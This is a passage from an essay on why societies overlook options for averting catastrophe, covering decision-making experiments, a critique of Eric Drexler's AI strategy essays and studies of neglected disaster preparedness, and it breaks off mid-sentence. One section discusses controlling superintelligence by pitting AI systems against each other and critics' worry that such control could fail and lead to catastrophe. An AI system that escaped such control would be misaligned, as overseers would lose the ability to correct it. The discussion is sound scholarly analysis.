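People even overlook some of what they want from a decision. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list their objectives in choosing a business school. The 62 students who did the task correctly each listed about seven. They then read a list of 28 possible objectives and ticked an average of nearly 14 as relevant to them. More than half of these were missing from their own lists, and 71% of the students had left out at least one of the five they ranked highest. They had left out an average of four of their top ten, so the longer list probably didn't just tempt them to tick things they don't really care about.

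A missing item can be hard to notice even in a professional analysis. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published a study of fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. They found that when branches were missing, people made too little allowance for the causes left out. Bond and colleagues cite this "pruning bias" among the evidence that people struggle to produce complete sets of explanations. Gettys's subjects made a similar mistake with lists of explanations, and were sometimes up to three times too confident in the ones listed. An official who reads a diagram of how a reactor could fail may likewise be too sure that it covers everything.

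### What helps people find more options

In four further studies, Siebert and Keeney found that people came up with more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts. A government preparing for an epidemic could, for example, ask separately how to keep hospitals staffed and how to keep food deliveries running. Since people forget many of their objectives, the government should probably collect them from several people first.

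General questions also work better than examples. In one of Gettys's experiments, students worked on the parking problem until they said they had no more ideas. Some then received general strategies, such as getting more parking without building more spaces, and others specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together. Students given strategies thought of an average of 1.7 new kinds of action out of a possible six, while those given examples thought of only 0.5. Most students given examples produced minor variations on them. The students had known enough to think of the other actions, but needed a broader question to bring them to mind. Similarly, an official who has only ever discussed the number of nuclear weapons might think of food stockpiles if somebody asked her how people could survive a war.

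Training in how to analyse a problem had a similar effect. Students who practised on a problem about famine in India came up with 1.5 new kinds of parking action in a second session, compared with 0.7 for students who just tried again. A third group, which had only memorised earlier answers, came up with 1.0, and the difference between this group and the trained students could have been due to chance. But the trained students thought more often of indirect approaches, such as reducing the number of people who need to park.

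Combining several people's lists also helps, provided they make them separately. When people had to guess students' subjects, one person's list had a 34% chance of including the right answer. Groups of four who talked reached 43%, but the combined lists of four people who had worked alone reached 54%. On the parking problem, pairs who talked did no better than one person. A foresight workshop where everyone starts talking immediately may therefore be a poor way to collect options.

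Scenarios may also narrow people's thinking. In another experiment, people read about a young man who takes over his late father's car dealership, and wrote a story in which it succeeded or failed because of either his personality or the economy. They then wrote at least five alternative stories, but continued to focus on whichever cause they had started with. The two-axis method that the Government Office for Science teaches might reduce this problem, because planners choose the contrasting forces before anyone writes a story.

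Gettys recommended choosing people who are good at producing varied ideas, training them to analyse problems, and having them work separately before combining their lists. He expected these methods to work well together but hadn't tested the combination.

### Options in real organisations

Few researchers have followed real decisions to see whether considering more options leads to better results. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, did so for 356 decisions by companies, public agencies and non-profit organisations in the United States and Canada. He interviewed the people involved, classified how they had made each decision, and followed what happened for two years. Managers developed more than one option in less than 20% of the decisions. When they did, the success rate was 70% instead of 56%.

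In one case, an air-conditioning manufacturer accepted a licence to sell another company's solar heat pump on condition that it develop a crucial part. It worked for eight years without finding a suitable material for the part. The chief executive never tried to redesign the pump to work without the part, or to find another way to heat and cool homes efficiently. He gave up only when energy became cheaper and the project lost its purpose.

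Managers began with a ready-made idea like this in 37% of cases, and their organisations were fully using 42% of the resulting solutions after two years. In another 30% of cases, managers began by setting an objective, and 58% of their solutions were in full use by then. This fits Siebert and Keeney's finding that objectives help people think of alternatives. But Nutt did not run an experiment, and managers who set objectives and compared options may have succeeded because they were more capable, had more time, or faced easier decisions.

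A further problem is that Nutt measured success mainly by whether an organisation adopted a decision and kept to it. A completed merger counted as a success even if it later turned out badly, and a bad plan that a manager sensibly abandoned counted as a failure. Nutt mentions that managers can use alternatives to show the merits of a plan they already prefer, so some of the difference between 56% and 70% may come from more persuasive cases rather than better plans. His results support the claim that organisations rarely look at several options, but they are much weaker evidence that looking at more would prevent disasters.

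### Are short lists good enough?

A person may need only a short list of options. If options had random scores between 0 and 100, the best of three would average 75, the best of 10 about 91 and the best of 25 about 96. Someone who considered only three of 25 options would lose about 21 points on average, but a few more ideas would recover most of that. For many everyday decisions, the extra effort isn't worthwhile.

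Longer lists of options can also make choosing harder. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, gave 141 students six minutes each on problems about city parking, fundraising for a children's charity and saving energy at home. Two judges rated the quality of the options. Students who thought of more options tended to have a better best option but lower average quality. In the Oklahoma parking study, too, fewer than half of a typical student's ideas had any positive value.

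Whether the best option or the average matters more depends on how well people choose. Suppose a short list has options worth 80 and 60, and a longer one adds options worth 100, 40 and 20. The value of the best option rises from 80 to 100, but the average falls from 70 to 60. Someone who always picks the best option gains 20 from the longer list, while someone who picks at random loses 10 on average. Someone who identifies the best option some of the time and otherwise picks at random benefits from the longer list only if she succeeds more than a third of the time. This is a serious concern for catastrophic risk because a government often can't test its options before choosing one.

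Time pressure strengthens the case for a short list. Del Missier and colleagues describe research by Johnson and Raab on handball players who had to decide quickly what to do with the ball. The players' first ideas tended to be their best, and those who considered more options made worse choices, although another study had contrasting results. An official with a few minutes to respond to a missile alarm may be in a similar position. But governments have years to decide how to prepare for a pandemic or an asteroid, and can search for options before an emergency begins.

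Another objection is that governments don't rely on one person's list. They can learn from advisers, universities and foreign governments, and the people they consult may be closer to Engelmann and Gettys's graduate students than to the typical undergraduate. If each of 100 people had a 3% chance of thinking of an option, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would think of it. But this assumes they think independently, and people with the same training may overlook the same things. Someone also has to collect their ideas and show them to the decision-maker, or she will have no more options to consider than before.

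No experiment of this kind directly measures the options that nobody has thought of. Gettys's list of 25 good parking actions came from the participants themselves, so he treats it as a minimum. His scores were also people's judgements of how useful the actions would be, and nobody tested them. The studies are good evidence that individuals overlook options that other people can see and would rate highly, but we can't infer from them how often a whole society overlooks an option that would have prevented a catastrophe.

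## Drexler's argument about unexplored options for AI

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the fullest case that a society can endanger itself by failing to see its options. He became known in 1986 for *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that could build things with atomic precision, and has more recently written *AI Prospects*, a long series of essays on AI. In the introductory essay, he argues that advanced AI could create good options that might become real if enough people understood them. Without that understanding, he thinks, governments may pursue obsolete and dangerous goals, such as offensive military superiority.

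### Spectators and participants

In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, Drexler contrasts two ways of thinking about the future. Spectators start from the present, imagine what might happen next and estimate the odds of success. Participants start from the outcome they want, work back to what it requires, and compare ways of getting there, which Drexler calls backward chaining. He thinks spectators reason like scientists, who make estimates, and participants like engineers, who make proposals.

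Many of Drexler's examples concern superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities far beyond those of humans. A superintelligent system could exploit any flaw in software, so a secure world probably requires software that is mathematically proven to work as intended. Producing enough of these proofs probably requires AI that can write them. People who reason backward from a secure world can therefore see that it would be useful to start developing this kind of AI now. They might never think of this if they only asked how likely cyberattacks are.

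Drexler believes that thinking like a spectator becomes dangerous when a society has to solve several unprecedented problems to avoid disaster:

1. A good outcome requires several successes of a kind that nobody has achieved before.
2. A scenario with that many successes seems unrealistic.
3. People therefore pay little attention to the scenarios in which things go well.

Drexler tells his readers that this neglect threatens their lives. The neglect can be a mistake even if the estimate of the odds is correct. Suppose a good outcome requires four independent successes, each with a 30% chance. The chance of all four is less than 1%. A planning office that studied only scenarios with at least a 5% chance would ignore this outcome and never find out how to make it more likely. If work on the four problems raised each chance to 40%, the chance of a good outcome would more than triple, to about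 2.6%.

There is little systematic evidence on how much people neglect such scenarios. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, Ammann agrees that there are few detailed stories about how things could go well with AI, and sets out to tell one. But Ammann thinks such a story is useful only if it fits its author's best guess of how the world works and takes the risks seriously. A story without these limits could make anything look achievable.

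Drexler also describes a different kind of neglect from the one in the Oklahoma experiments. The students in those experiments didn't think of better ways to deal with a parking shortage, whereas an official may have heard of an option and dismissed it as unrealistic. Asking her for more ideas won't help in that case, because she needs evidence that the option could work.

### When to assume success

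Drexler argues that people who work backward from a good outcome can focus on one problem and assume that others will be solved, because any future that goes well includes all the necessary solutions. Some of those solutions may make the remaining problems easier. He gives most weight to people's ability to direct what superintelligence does. If they can't direct it, he argues, nothing else matters, so every plan worth making can assume that powerful AI will help carry it out.

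By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of solving problems X, Y and Z is

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) × P(Y | Z) × P(X | Y, Z)

Suppose three problems each have a 10% chance of being solved: steering superintelligence, building reliable defences, and checking that rival countries keep their agreements. Someone who treats them as independent would put the chance of solving all three at 0.1%. But if steerable superintelligence would raise the chance of solving each of the others to 80%, the chance of solving all three is 10% × 80% × 80%, or 6.4%, which is 64 times as high. Drexler is therefore right that people who consider each problem separately can be far too pessimistic. But a planner who assumes that superintelligence will be steerable would put the chance of success at 64%, and may forget that it is only 6.4% when the chance of failing to steer superintelligence is included.

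Whether that matters depends on the decision. The engineers who designed the Apollo lunar lander could assume that the rocket would reach the Moon, because the lander would be useless otherwise, but NASA couldn't assume this when deciding whether to put astronauts on the rocket.

To put this more generally, let p be the probability that people can steer superintelligence. The expected utility of an act A is

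p × U(A, steerable) + (1 − p) × U(A, not steerable)

If all acts lead to equally bad outcomes when superintelligence isn't steerable, the last term is the same for every act. A planner can then choose the best act without knowing p, as Drexler recommends. This doesn't work if the choice of act affects p, or if some acts would help even when superintelligence isn't steerable.

A treaty to slow down AI development might do both. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of preventing disaster whether or not superintelligence is steerable, while Drexler's approach has a 64% chance if superintelligence is steerable and no chance otherwise. Someone who assumed steerability would reject the treaty. But if p is 10%, the treaty is about three times as likely to succeed as Drexler's approach, which is better only if p is above about 31%. Participants therefore need to know the odds when they choose between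 plans that depend on different assumptions. They might also combine the plans. If a slowdown gave researchers time to raise p from 10% to 30%, Drexler's approach would then have about a 19% chance of success, up from 6.4%.

### Would abundance reduce conflict?

Drexler thinks people overlook the possibility of a world so rich that its great powers have little reason to fight over resources. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed total, so one can gain only if the other loses. He then supposes that AI makes the total much larger. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if people can reach it and it would leave almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

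Drexler measures utility by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same utility. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is as good as going from $100 million to $200 million. A party could share the new total equally or try to seize 90% of it. Drexler doesn't calculate how risky the attempt must be to make it a mistake, but the calculation is simple if failure leaves each party with its original half.

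Let the total grow from 1 to T. An equal split multiplies each party's holdings by T, which adds ln T to its utility. Taking 90% multiplies them by 1.8T. If the attempt fails with probability f, it is a mistake when

(1 − f) × ln(1.8T) < ln T

| New total (T) | Gain from an equal split | Gain from taking 90% | Attempt is a mistake if f is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
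| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

Taking 90% instead of half is worth an extra 0.59 however much the total grows, but a party that tries and fails gives up more when growth is larger. With growth of 50%, a party with even odds of success should try to seize 90%. With thousandfold growth, a party should settle for half unless its chance of success is more than about 92%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that utility rises with the logarithm of resources. If utility rose in direct proportion to resources, the threshold would fall only from 71% to 44%. Drexler thinks the logarithm may understate his case, because most people would care much more about doubling an ordinary income than an enormous windfall.

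He also says that the parties must treat the whole expansion as one decision. Seventeen successive increases of 50% produce roughly thousandfold growth, but if the parties considered only one increase at a time, the threshold would be 59% each time. Growth that is very fast by historical standards might therefore do little for peace if governments didn't look far enough ahead.

Failure could also leave the parties much worse off than when they started. Drexler mentions global destruction as a possible result of conflict. If a failed attempt led to a war that destroyed 99% of what each party originally had, the threshold would be about 10.5% with growth of 50%, and about 5% with thousandfold growth. Most of the deterrence would then come from the fear of war, and abundance would add comparatively little.

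Abundance might also make an attempt more likely to succeed. With growth of 50%, a party left with 10% of the total would have 0.15, much less than its original 0.5, so it would have good reason to resist. With thousandfold growth, it would have 100, or 200 times what it started with, and might prefer to give in. An aggressive government that expected this could estimate its chance of failure at below 8%.

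The calculation also leaves out power relative to rivals, which some governments may care about more than how much they have. In the extreme case, a government that cared only about its share would lose nothing if a failed attempt returned it to a half share, so no amount of growth would deter it. Drexler thinks great wealth would make inequality of status easier to live with, but he concedes the desire for power over others remains a problem.

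The calculation also leaves out security. A country with 10% of the new total might be rich and still fear what its neighbour could do with the other 90%. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance changes what rivals want but doesn't make them safe from each other. He believes they could become safe if they used AI to build effective defences on a huge scale and to check on each other without exposing all their secrets.

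### Security and distrust

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) gives rough payoffs for two rival powers, each of which can seek either shared security or domination. If both seek shared security, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, either could end up with 100 or −100.

Drexler argues that rival governments don't consider mutual cooperation because they think shared security is technically impossible. Neither side will accept being dominated by the other, so an arms race seems to be the only realistic option left. He calls this a failure of knowledge and imagination. He observes that people often assume superintelligent AI could do almost anything, yet take for granted that it couldn't make countries secure against each other.

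Knowing that they could cooperate wouldn't be enough to make governments do so, however. If the other side cooperates, a government gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If the other side seeks domination, a government that does the same has an even chance of 100 or −100, for an average of 0, while one that cooperates gets −100. Each government therefore does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Drexler says that rational and informed states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other, but the payoffs alone give them no reason for such confidence.

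Verification could provide one. Suppose that each government has a probability q of detecting a bid for domination in time to respond, and that a response turns the bid into an even contest worth 0 on average. A government should then cooperate if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is above

(100 / 95) × (1 − q)

If q is 50%, it has to be about 53% sure of its rival, but only about 11% sure if q is 90%. If q is below 5%, even complete trust isn't enough, because the rival's goodwill would only make a bid for domination more tempting. Better verification can therefore make up for a lack of trust, which supports Drexler's emphasis on verification. But his payoffs count mainly material gains, and he admits that they may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. If they do, domination is worth more than he assumes, and verification would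 have to be better.

Drexler gives general reasons for expecting such defences to be possible, but he doesn't give a design. He says that advanced AI in the right places could thwart anything. For example, even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic once it started, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the pathogen. He acknowledges that systems with this much power to intervene could lead to a dystopia.

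Attackers would have advanced AI as well, so it isn't obvious that defenders would win. Drexler (2024), in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, answers that defenders don't need better technology if they can deploy far more of it. Verified agreements could allow them to build defences at massive scale while preventing anyone from deploying new offensive weapons. This answer is reasonable once the agreements are in place, but the plan offers less protection while countries are still negotiating them.

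### Preparing plans before leaders want them

Drexler doesn't expect governments to change course now, and considers it unrealistic to propose that they reverse current trends. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he recommends contingency plans for a change of course late in the race. No government can be sure how fast AI will advance, what weapons its rivals will develop or who would win a war fought with AI. He expects this uncertainty to last and to put growing pressure on leaders to consider alternatives.

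Analysts and planners can work on those alternatives while official policy stays the same. According to Drexler, their leaders need not endorse anything until circumstances require it. If events then discredit the existing policy, leaders can use the plans even if they never asked for them.

Drexler sketches how this might happen. Studies of AI-based defences first lead to unofficial talks between experts from rival countries (track-two diplomacy). As uncertainty grows, governments are forced to reconsider their strategies, and they turn to the plans these experts have prepared. Urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine, and the rivals begin to verify each other's forces and deploy defences. They reach a stable balance in which they keep their independence and their remaining disputes no longer threaten everyone's survival. Drexler explains where the plans come from better than he explains why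 urgency would lead to cooperation rather than panic.

He had already described much of this strategy in a talk with the same title as the later essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018). He said that the technologies officials find credible don't overlap at all with those that physics and engineering make realistic. His solution is to discuss milder versions of the realistic technologies, which raise the same policy questions. Officials may not be willing to discuss capturing energy on the scale of the solar system, but they will discuss very cheap solar power. Experts can use such cases to draft agreements, then wait for what he calls "a hard shove from reality".

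Political scientists have described a similar process in ordinary policymaking. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon studied how health and transport proposals reached the US federal government's agenda. He found that specialists develop proposals largely independently of officials' current concerns and of political events such as elections. Occasionally a crisis or a new administration opens a "policy window", and advocates can offer a proposal they already have as a solution to a problem officials now want to solve. They may have spent years getting people used to the idea. The economist Milton Friedman similarly wrote in the 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

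Kingdon and Friedman support Drexler's view that it can be worth preparing a plan that no leader currently wants, but they give less reason to think that the best plan will be adopted. Generals and arms manufacturers will have plans ready too, and a frightened government may prefer a bigger arsenal to mutual inspection. Nutt's study of organisations also suggests that starting with a ready-made idea has a drawback.

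Drexler's task is also harder than the one Kingdon's advocates faced in other ways. They needed a policy window in one country, whereas he needs several rivals to become receptive at about the same time. This is one reason he wants analysts to build contacts with influential thinkers on the other side. He also hopes that governments will change course before a crisis, although Friedman thought only a crisis would make them do so. The opportunity may also be brief. Drexler thinks the military transformation might take years but could take only months, which would leave little time to correct a poor plan.

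Another proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, builds on Drexler's idea of coercive cooperation, in which one country pressures another to accept an arrangement that benefits both. It argues that a political window for close global cooperation will probably open as the dangers become apparent, and that countries make this more likely by preparing early. Drexler similarly recommends warning a rival about the natural dangers of an arms race instead of threatening to punish it. Such a warning is more believable because it doesn't depend on a country carrying out a threat that would also hurt itself.

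### Criticisms

Drexler's plans depend on superintelligence that people can steer, and critics doubt that his method of steering it would work. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he compares this method to the way institutions send spacecraft to the Moon without any one person controlling or understanding the whole project. Several AI systems would propose plans and others would look for flaws in them. People would choose among the plans, and specialised systems would carry out limited tasks with fixed budgets. He thinks systems with opposing roles would be unlikely to conspire, so people wouldn't have to trust every one of them.

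One objection is that people can be confident of controlling an AI system only if its work is narrow enough. As systems become more general, they behave more like agents and less like tools, and people's control over narrow systems may not extend to them. Using controlled systems to control more capable ones could become unstable, and a catastrophe would then follow unless the most capable systems had goals that were good for people. Drexler agrees that dangerous agents are possible. According to the blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he assumes that someone will eventually build one, and hopes that people will by then have superintelligent services to help contain it. His answer therefore depends on those services being developed before a dangerous agent is.

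Critics also argue that the most important neglected option may be an international treaty to slow AI development until researchers know how to make it safe. Such a treaty would be an unprecedented success, and Drexler's own argument implies that people might dismiss it too quickly for that reason. He sets it aside because he thinks competition leaves governments with few choices in the near term. But he expects the same rivals to agree later to inspections and a transformation of their armed forces, once AI has made verification easier and the dangers more obvious. Deciding whether to wait for these advantages requires estimating the odds of a disaster in the meantime. The treaty is also no longer entirely neglected, since governments and AI companies argued openly about a slowdown in 2026.

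Even sympathetic readers find gaps. Cotton-Barratt, in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, describes the strategy as a kind of judo, in which Drexler tries to arrange things so that powerful people will push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. Cotton-Barratt admires his work but lists several questions about which he doesn't say much:

- When would people want AI agents even if they had powerful systems that weren't agents?
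- Will the cost of very large models concentrate economic power in a few companies?
- Which effects of AI will come first?
- How might a world with such great capabilities go badly wrong?
- Where could events take different paths, and what could people do to influence them?
- Which technical or policy work would be most valuable?

Cotton-Barratt adds that Drexler sometimes touches on several of these. Still, the last two are a serious omission in an argument addressed to participants, because backward chaining is useful only if it reaches something a person can do now. One commenter on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* complains that Drexler also ignored such questions when people asked them about his earlier work. Other readers found his *Framework* essay too vague to explain how anything would happen. Drexler says in the essay that he had Claude, an AI model, identify and summarise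 the core of his series, and then steered and edited the result.

Other doubts come from Drexler's forecasting record. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022), he predicted in 1986 that within 30 years people would have molecular assemblers, which are roughly fast 3D printers that place individual atoms. Molecular assemblers still don't exist. *A Double Feature on the Extropians* recounts that in 1995 he and six other members of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists, estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. One critic claims that Drexler's long-range forecasts were the worst of the seven, and asks why anyone should trust his views on AI.

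Drexler now makes few predictions with dates, and people can judge an argument about what is possible without trusting his sense of timing. He points out that in 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the physical principles behind an analysis of atomically precise manufacturing and called for a research programme. But this example also shows that little may happen after something is found to be possible. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* attributes the failure of his nanotechnology prediction to his assumption that at least one government could still run projects like the Manhattan Project and Apollo. His plan for AI requires several governments to run a project on roughly that scale, quickly and in cooperation with their rivals. He expects AI to do much of the work, but governments would still have to decide to use it for this.

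## The case that knowledge is not what is missing

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) recounts how the planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008. Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005, before the work was finished. Officials knew from Betsy that a hurricane could flood the city, and they had already chosen a remedy.

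Sceptics about foresight think this is what usually happens. They expect the six-link chain from knowledge to lower risk to break late, when decision-makers have to choose an option that works. A better forecast or a longer list of options wouldn't have finished the levees any sooner. Even diligent, intelligent officials can fail to choose an option that works. A president can neglect a known danger because preventing it wins no votes, and a government can join an arms race it expects to regret because its rival may not hold back.

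### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county during the three years before each election. They separated disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They controlled for each county's permanent characteristics, national conditions in each election year, recent disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

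Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending did not. If the president's party raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, it could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, which works out nationally to one extra vote for about $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

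Yet preparedness worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more spending on it over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the following term by about 0.105%. The government spent about $670 million on preparedness over two terms, and damage averaged $47 billion a term, so an extra dollar saved

(0.105% × $47 billion) / (1% × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

in a single term. A levee goes on working after that, but it wears out, and people value a future saving less than an immediate one. With 6% wear and 4% interest a year, the first term's saving is worth about $5 today, the next term's about $3.40, and so on, for a total of about $15.

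This figure is rough, with a margin of error running from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average, and the next dollar might save less if the government has already built the most useful projects. But even $3 would be a good return. A president could spend $291 million, about a dollar per American, on preparedness and prevent more than $4 billion of damage, or spend it on relief and gain nearly 11,000 votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

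Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters behave like this. Spending over three years had much the same effect as spending in the final year, so voters weren't only rewarding what happened just before an election. They ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, so the problem wasn't just that a successor got the credit. It did matter who received the money, since payments to individuals won votes and grants that helped towns clear debris did not. Hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward such payments.

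If presidents respond to these incentives, giving them a better hurricane forecast won't make them build more levees. But perhaps voters ignore preparedness because they don't know how well it works, since nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented. In that case knowledge is missing, but among voters rather than presidents.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had been through disasters, by their own account or according to official records for their county, gave no more to preparedness than others did, and neither did people who thought a disaster was likely where they lived. More patient people gave slightly more to preparedness.

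A randomly chosen group read, before dividing the money, that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They gave about $50 million to preparedness, while the group that read nothing about either policy gave about $44 million. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. In a second experiment, people supported a flood-control dam somewhat more when it cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million.

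Information matters, but not very much. The informed group had just read that preparation could have avoided 93% of the cost of Katrina, and they still gave half the money to relief. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that from 1985 to 2010 the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, or about $3 million of every $100 million on preparedness. Voters' ignorance can't explain why the government spends so much less on preparedness than even uninformed voters say they want.

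Politicians may favor disaster relief over preparedness because they misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and ordinary Americans, and found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, legislators respond to what they think voters want but are still more willing to spend on relief. If this is right, legislators may already know enough about floods, and an opinion poll could do more good than a better flood forecast.

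Gilens, Mendelberg and Short challenge the idea of the short-sighted voter more directly in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, a forthcoming paper. They found strong support for prevention, even when people heard arguments against it and when it meant higher taxes or less disaster relief. Because people often tell researchers they support worthy causes, the paper also examines election results, which suggest that voters act on these preferences. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) adds that recent federal cuts have left state and local governments to pay for more of the prevention work.

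These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's if voters favour prevention when someone asks them about it directly but don't notice it in an ordinary budget. In January 2005 experts described the flood defences of California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Katrina, when 64% of Californians voted to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control. But concern faded, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern, a steep fall even though the two questions differed.

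Politicians who learn from a disaster may lose votes by acting on what they learned. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district. The change lasted, and it lost them support at later elections. It occurred mainly among members with safe seats, which suggests that others may have learned the same lesson but couldn't risk acting on it.

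### Warnings inside organisations

Elections can't explain why military and intelligence services fail to act on warnings. In 1941 American officials could read Japan's diplomatic code and expected a war, but the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised them. Roberta Wohlstetter examined why in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) and found no shortage of evidence. Japan had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in the harbour, and ten days before the attack the navy in Washington sent the Pacific Fleet a message it called a war warning.

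But officials received these signals among many others that pointed elsewhere, which Wohlstetter called noise. Japan was also collecting information about other ports, and the war warning mentioned likely attacks in South-East Asia. The army commander in Hawaii thought the main danger was sabotage, so he parked his aircraft close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On Wohlstetter's account, more intelligence might only have given officials more reports to sort through, when they needed a way to tell which ones mattered.

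In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins describe events that catch people off guard even though they had all the information they needed to anticipate them. One of their main examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which followed years of official reports about weak airport security. Bazerman and Watkins argue that prevention has a definite cost now and an uncertain benefit later, and that leaders expect little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen. The airlines, which would have had to pay for better security, also lobbied against it. A small group in that position may lobby harder than the many people who would benefit from prevention.

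More recent warnings about drones reached the top of the Pentagon. Semafor's *‘We’re not keeping up’* describes how Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, regularly gathered senior officials to prepare for wars fought with large numbers of intelligent weapons. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), a study completed in 2016 by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, concluded that robotics and AI would make war cheaper and faster, and reduce the advantage of expensive equipment such as $90 million jets. A decade later, in the war with Iran, the United States and its allies were firing million-dollar missiles at $20,000 drones.

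But Semafor also reports that defence officials had spent two decades promoting many ideas about what was wrong with the American military. Work's idea stands out now partly because events have supported it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told thought that ending had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

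An inquiry after a catastrophe has the same problem, because it looks for warnings of the event that happened and not for all the warnings of events that didn't. Suppose an intelligence service watches 100 countries, and two of them will go to war this year. It warns of 80% of wars and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other countries. On average it will issue

(2 × 0.8) + (98 × 0.1) = 11.4

warnings, of which only 1.6 will be correct. An official who dismissed every warning would be right about six times out of seven. When a war did break out, investigators would probably find a warning on his desk and conclude that he had ignored what he knew.

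The official might still have been wrong to dismiss the warning. With about a 14% chance that a given warning is correct, an early intervention that would reliably prevent a war is worthwhile if it costs less than about a seventh of the damage. But knowledge is part of the problem here, because the official can't tell a good warning from a bad one. If the service halved its false alarm rate, the chance that a given warning was correct would rise to about 25%, and he would have good reason to act more often.

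False alarms also make people slower to believe the next warning. About an hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, the American destroyer *Ward* reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Headquarters waited for confirmation because the fleet had received many false reports of submarines. Israel partly mobilised its forces in the spring of 1973 and no attack came, which may be one reason its leaders hesitated before Egypt and Syria attacked that October.

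In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto question accounts that mostly blame leaders who won't listen. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends partly on how much the recipient trusts the source and whether the warning suggests something the recipient could do. An analyst who says only that a region is unstable gives a minister little to act on, even if the analyst is right. Some cases that sceptics cite as failures of will may therefore be failures to produce useful knowledge or to present it well.

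### When rivals prefer to race

Even when everyone understands a danger perfectly, they can still bring it about. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous weapon or hold back. The table shows how good each outcome is for each country, with country A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

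Both would rather hold back together than race together. But as with Drexler's two rival powers, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1, even if they know all of this in advance.

Forecasts don't help, because A would still race even if its spies could find out for certain what B was going to do.

Better knowledge can help if the countries were wrong about the payoffs. Suppose research shows that a race is much more dangerous than they thought, so the value of racing together falls from 1 to −1. A country that expects its rival to race should now hold back, because holding back yields 0 instead of −1. But each country would still do best by racing alone, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. The sceptics' argument is strongest when both sides already understand the danger.

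Now suppose the countries can agree to inspections that catch a cheat 80% of the time, and that a country caught cheating suffers a penalty of 2. Racing while the other side holds back then pays, on average,

4 − (0.8 × 2) = 2.4

This is less than the 3 that a country gets if both hold back, so holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that does the same. A better forecast could not have produced this change, but the new option does so without either country needing to become more trusting or better informed about the danger.

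The inspections don't guarantee success. If both countries race and neither punishes the other, each still gets 1, and a country that held back alone would get 0. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, a country should hold back when

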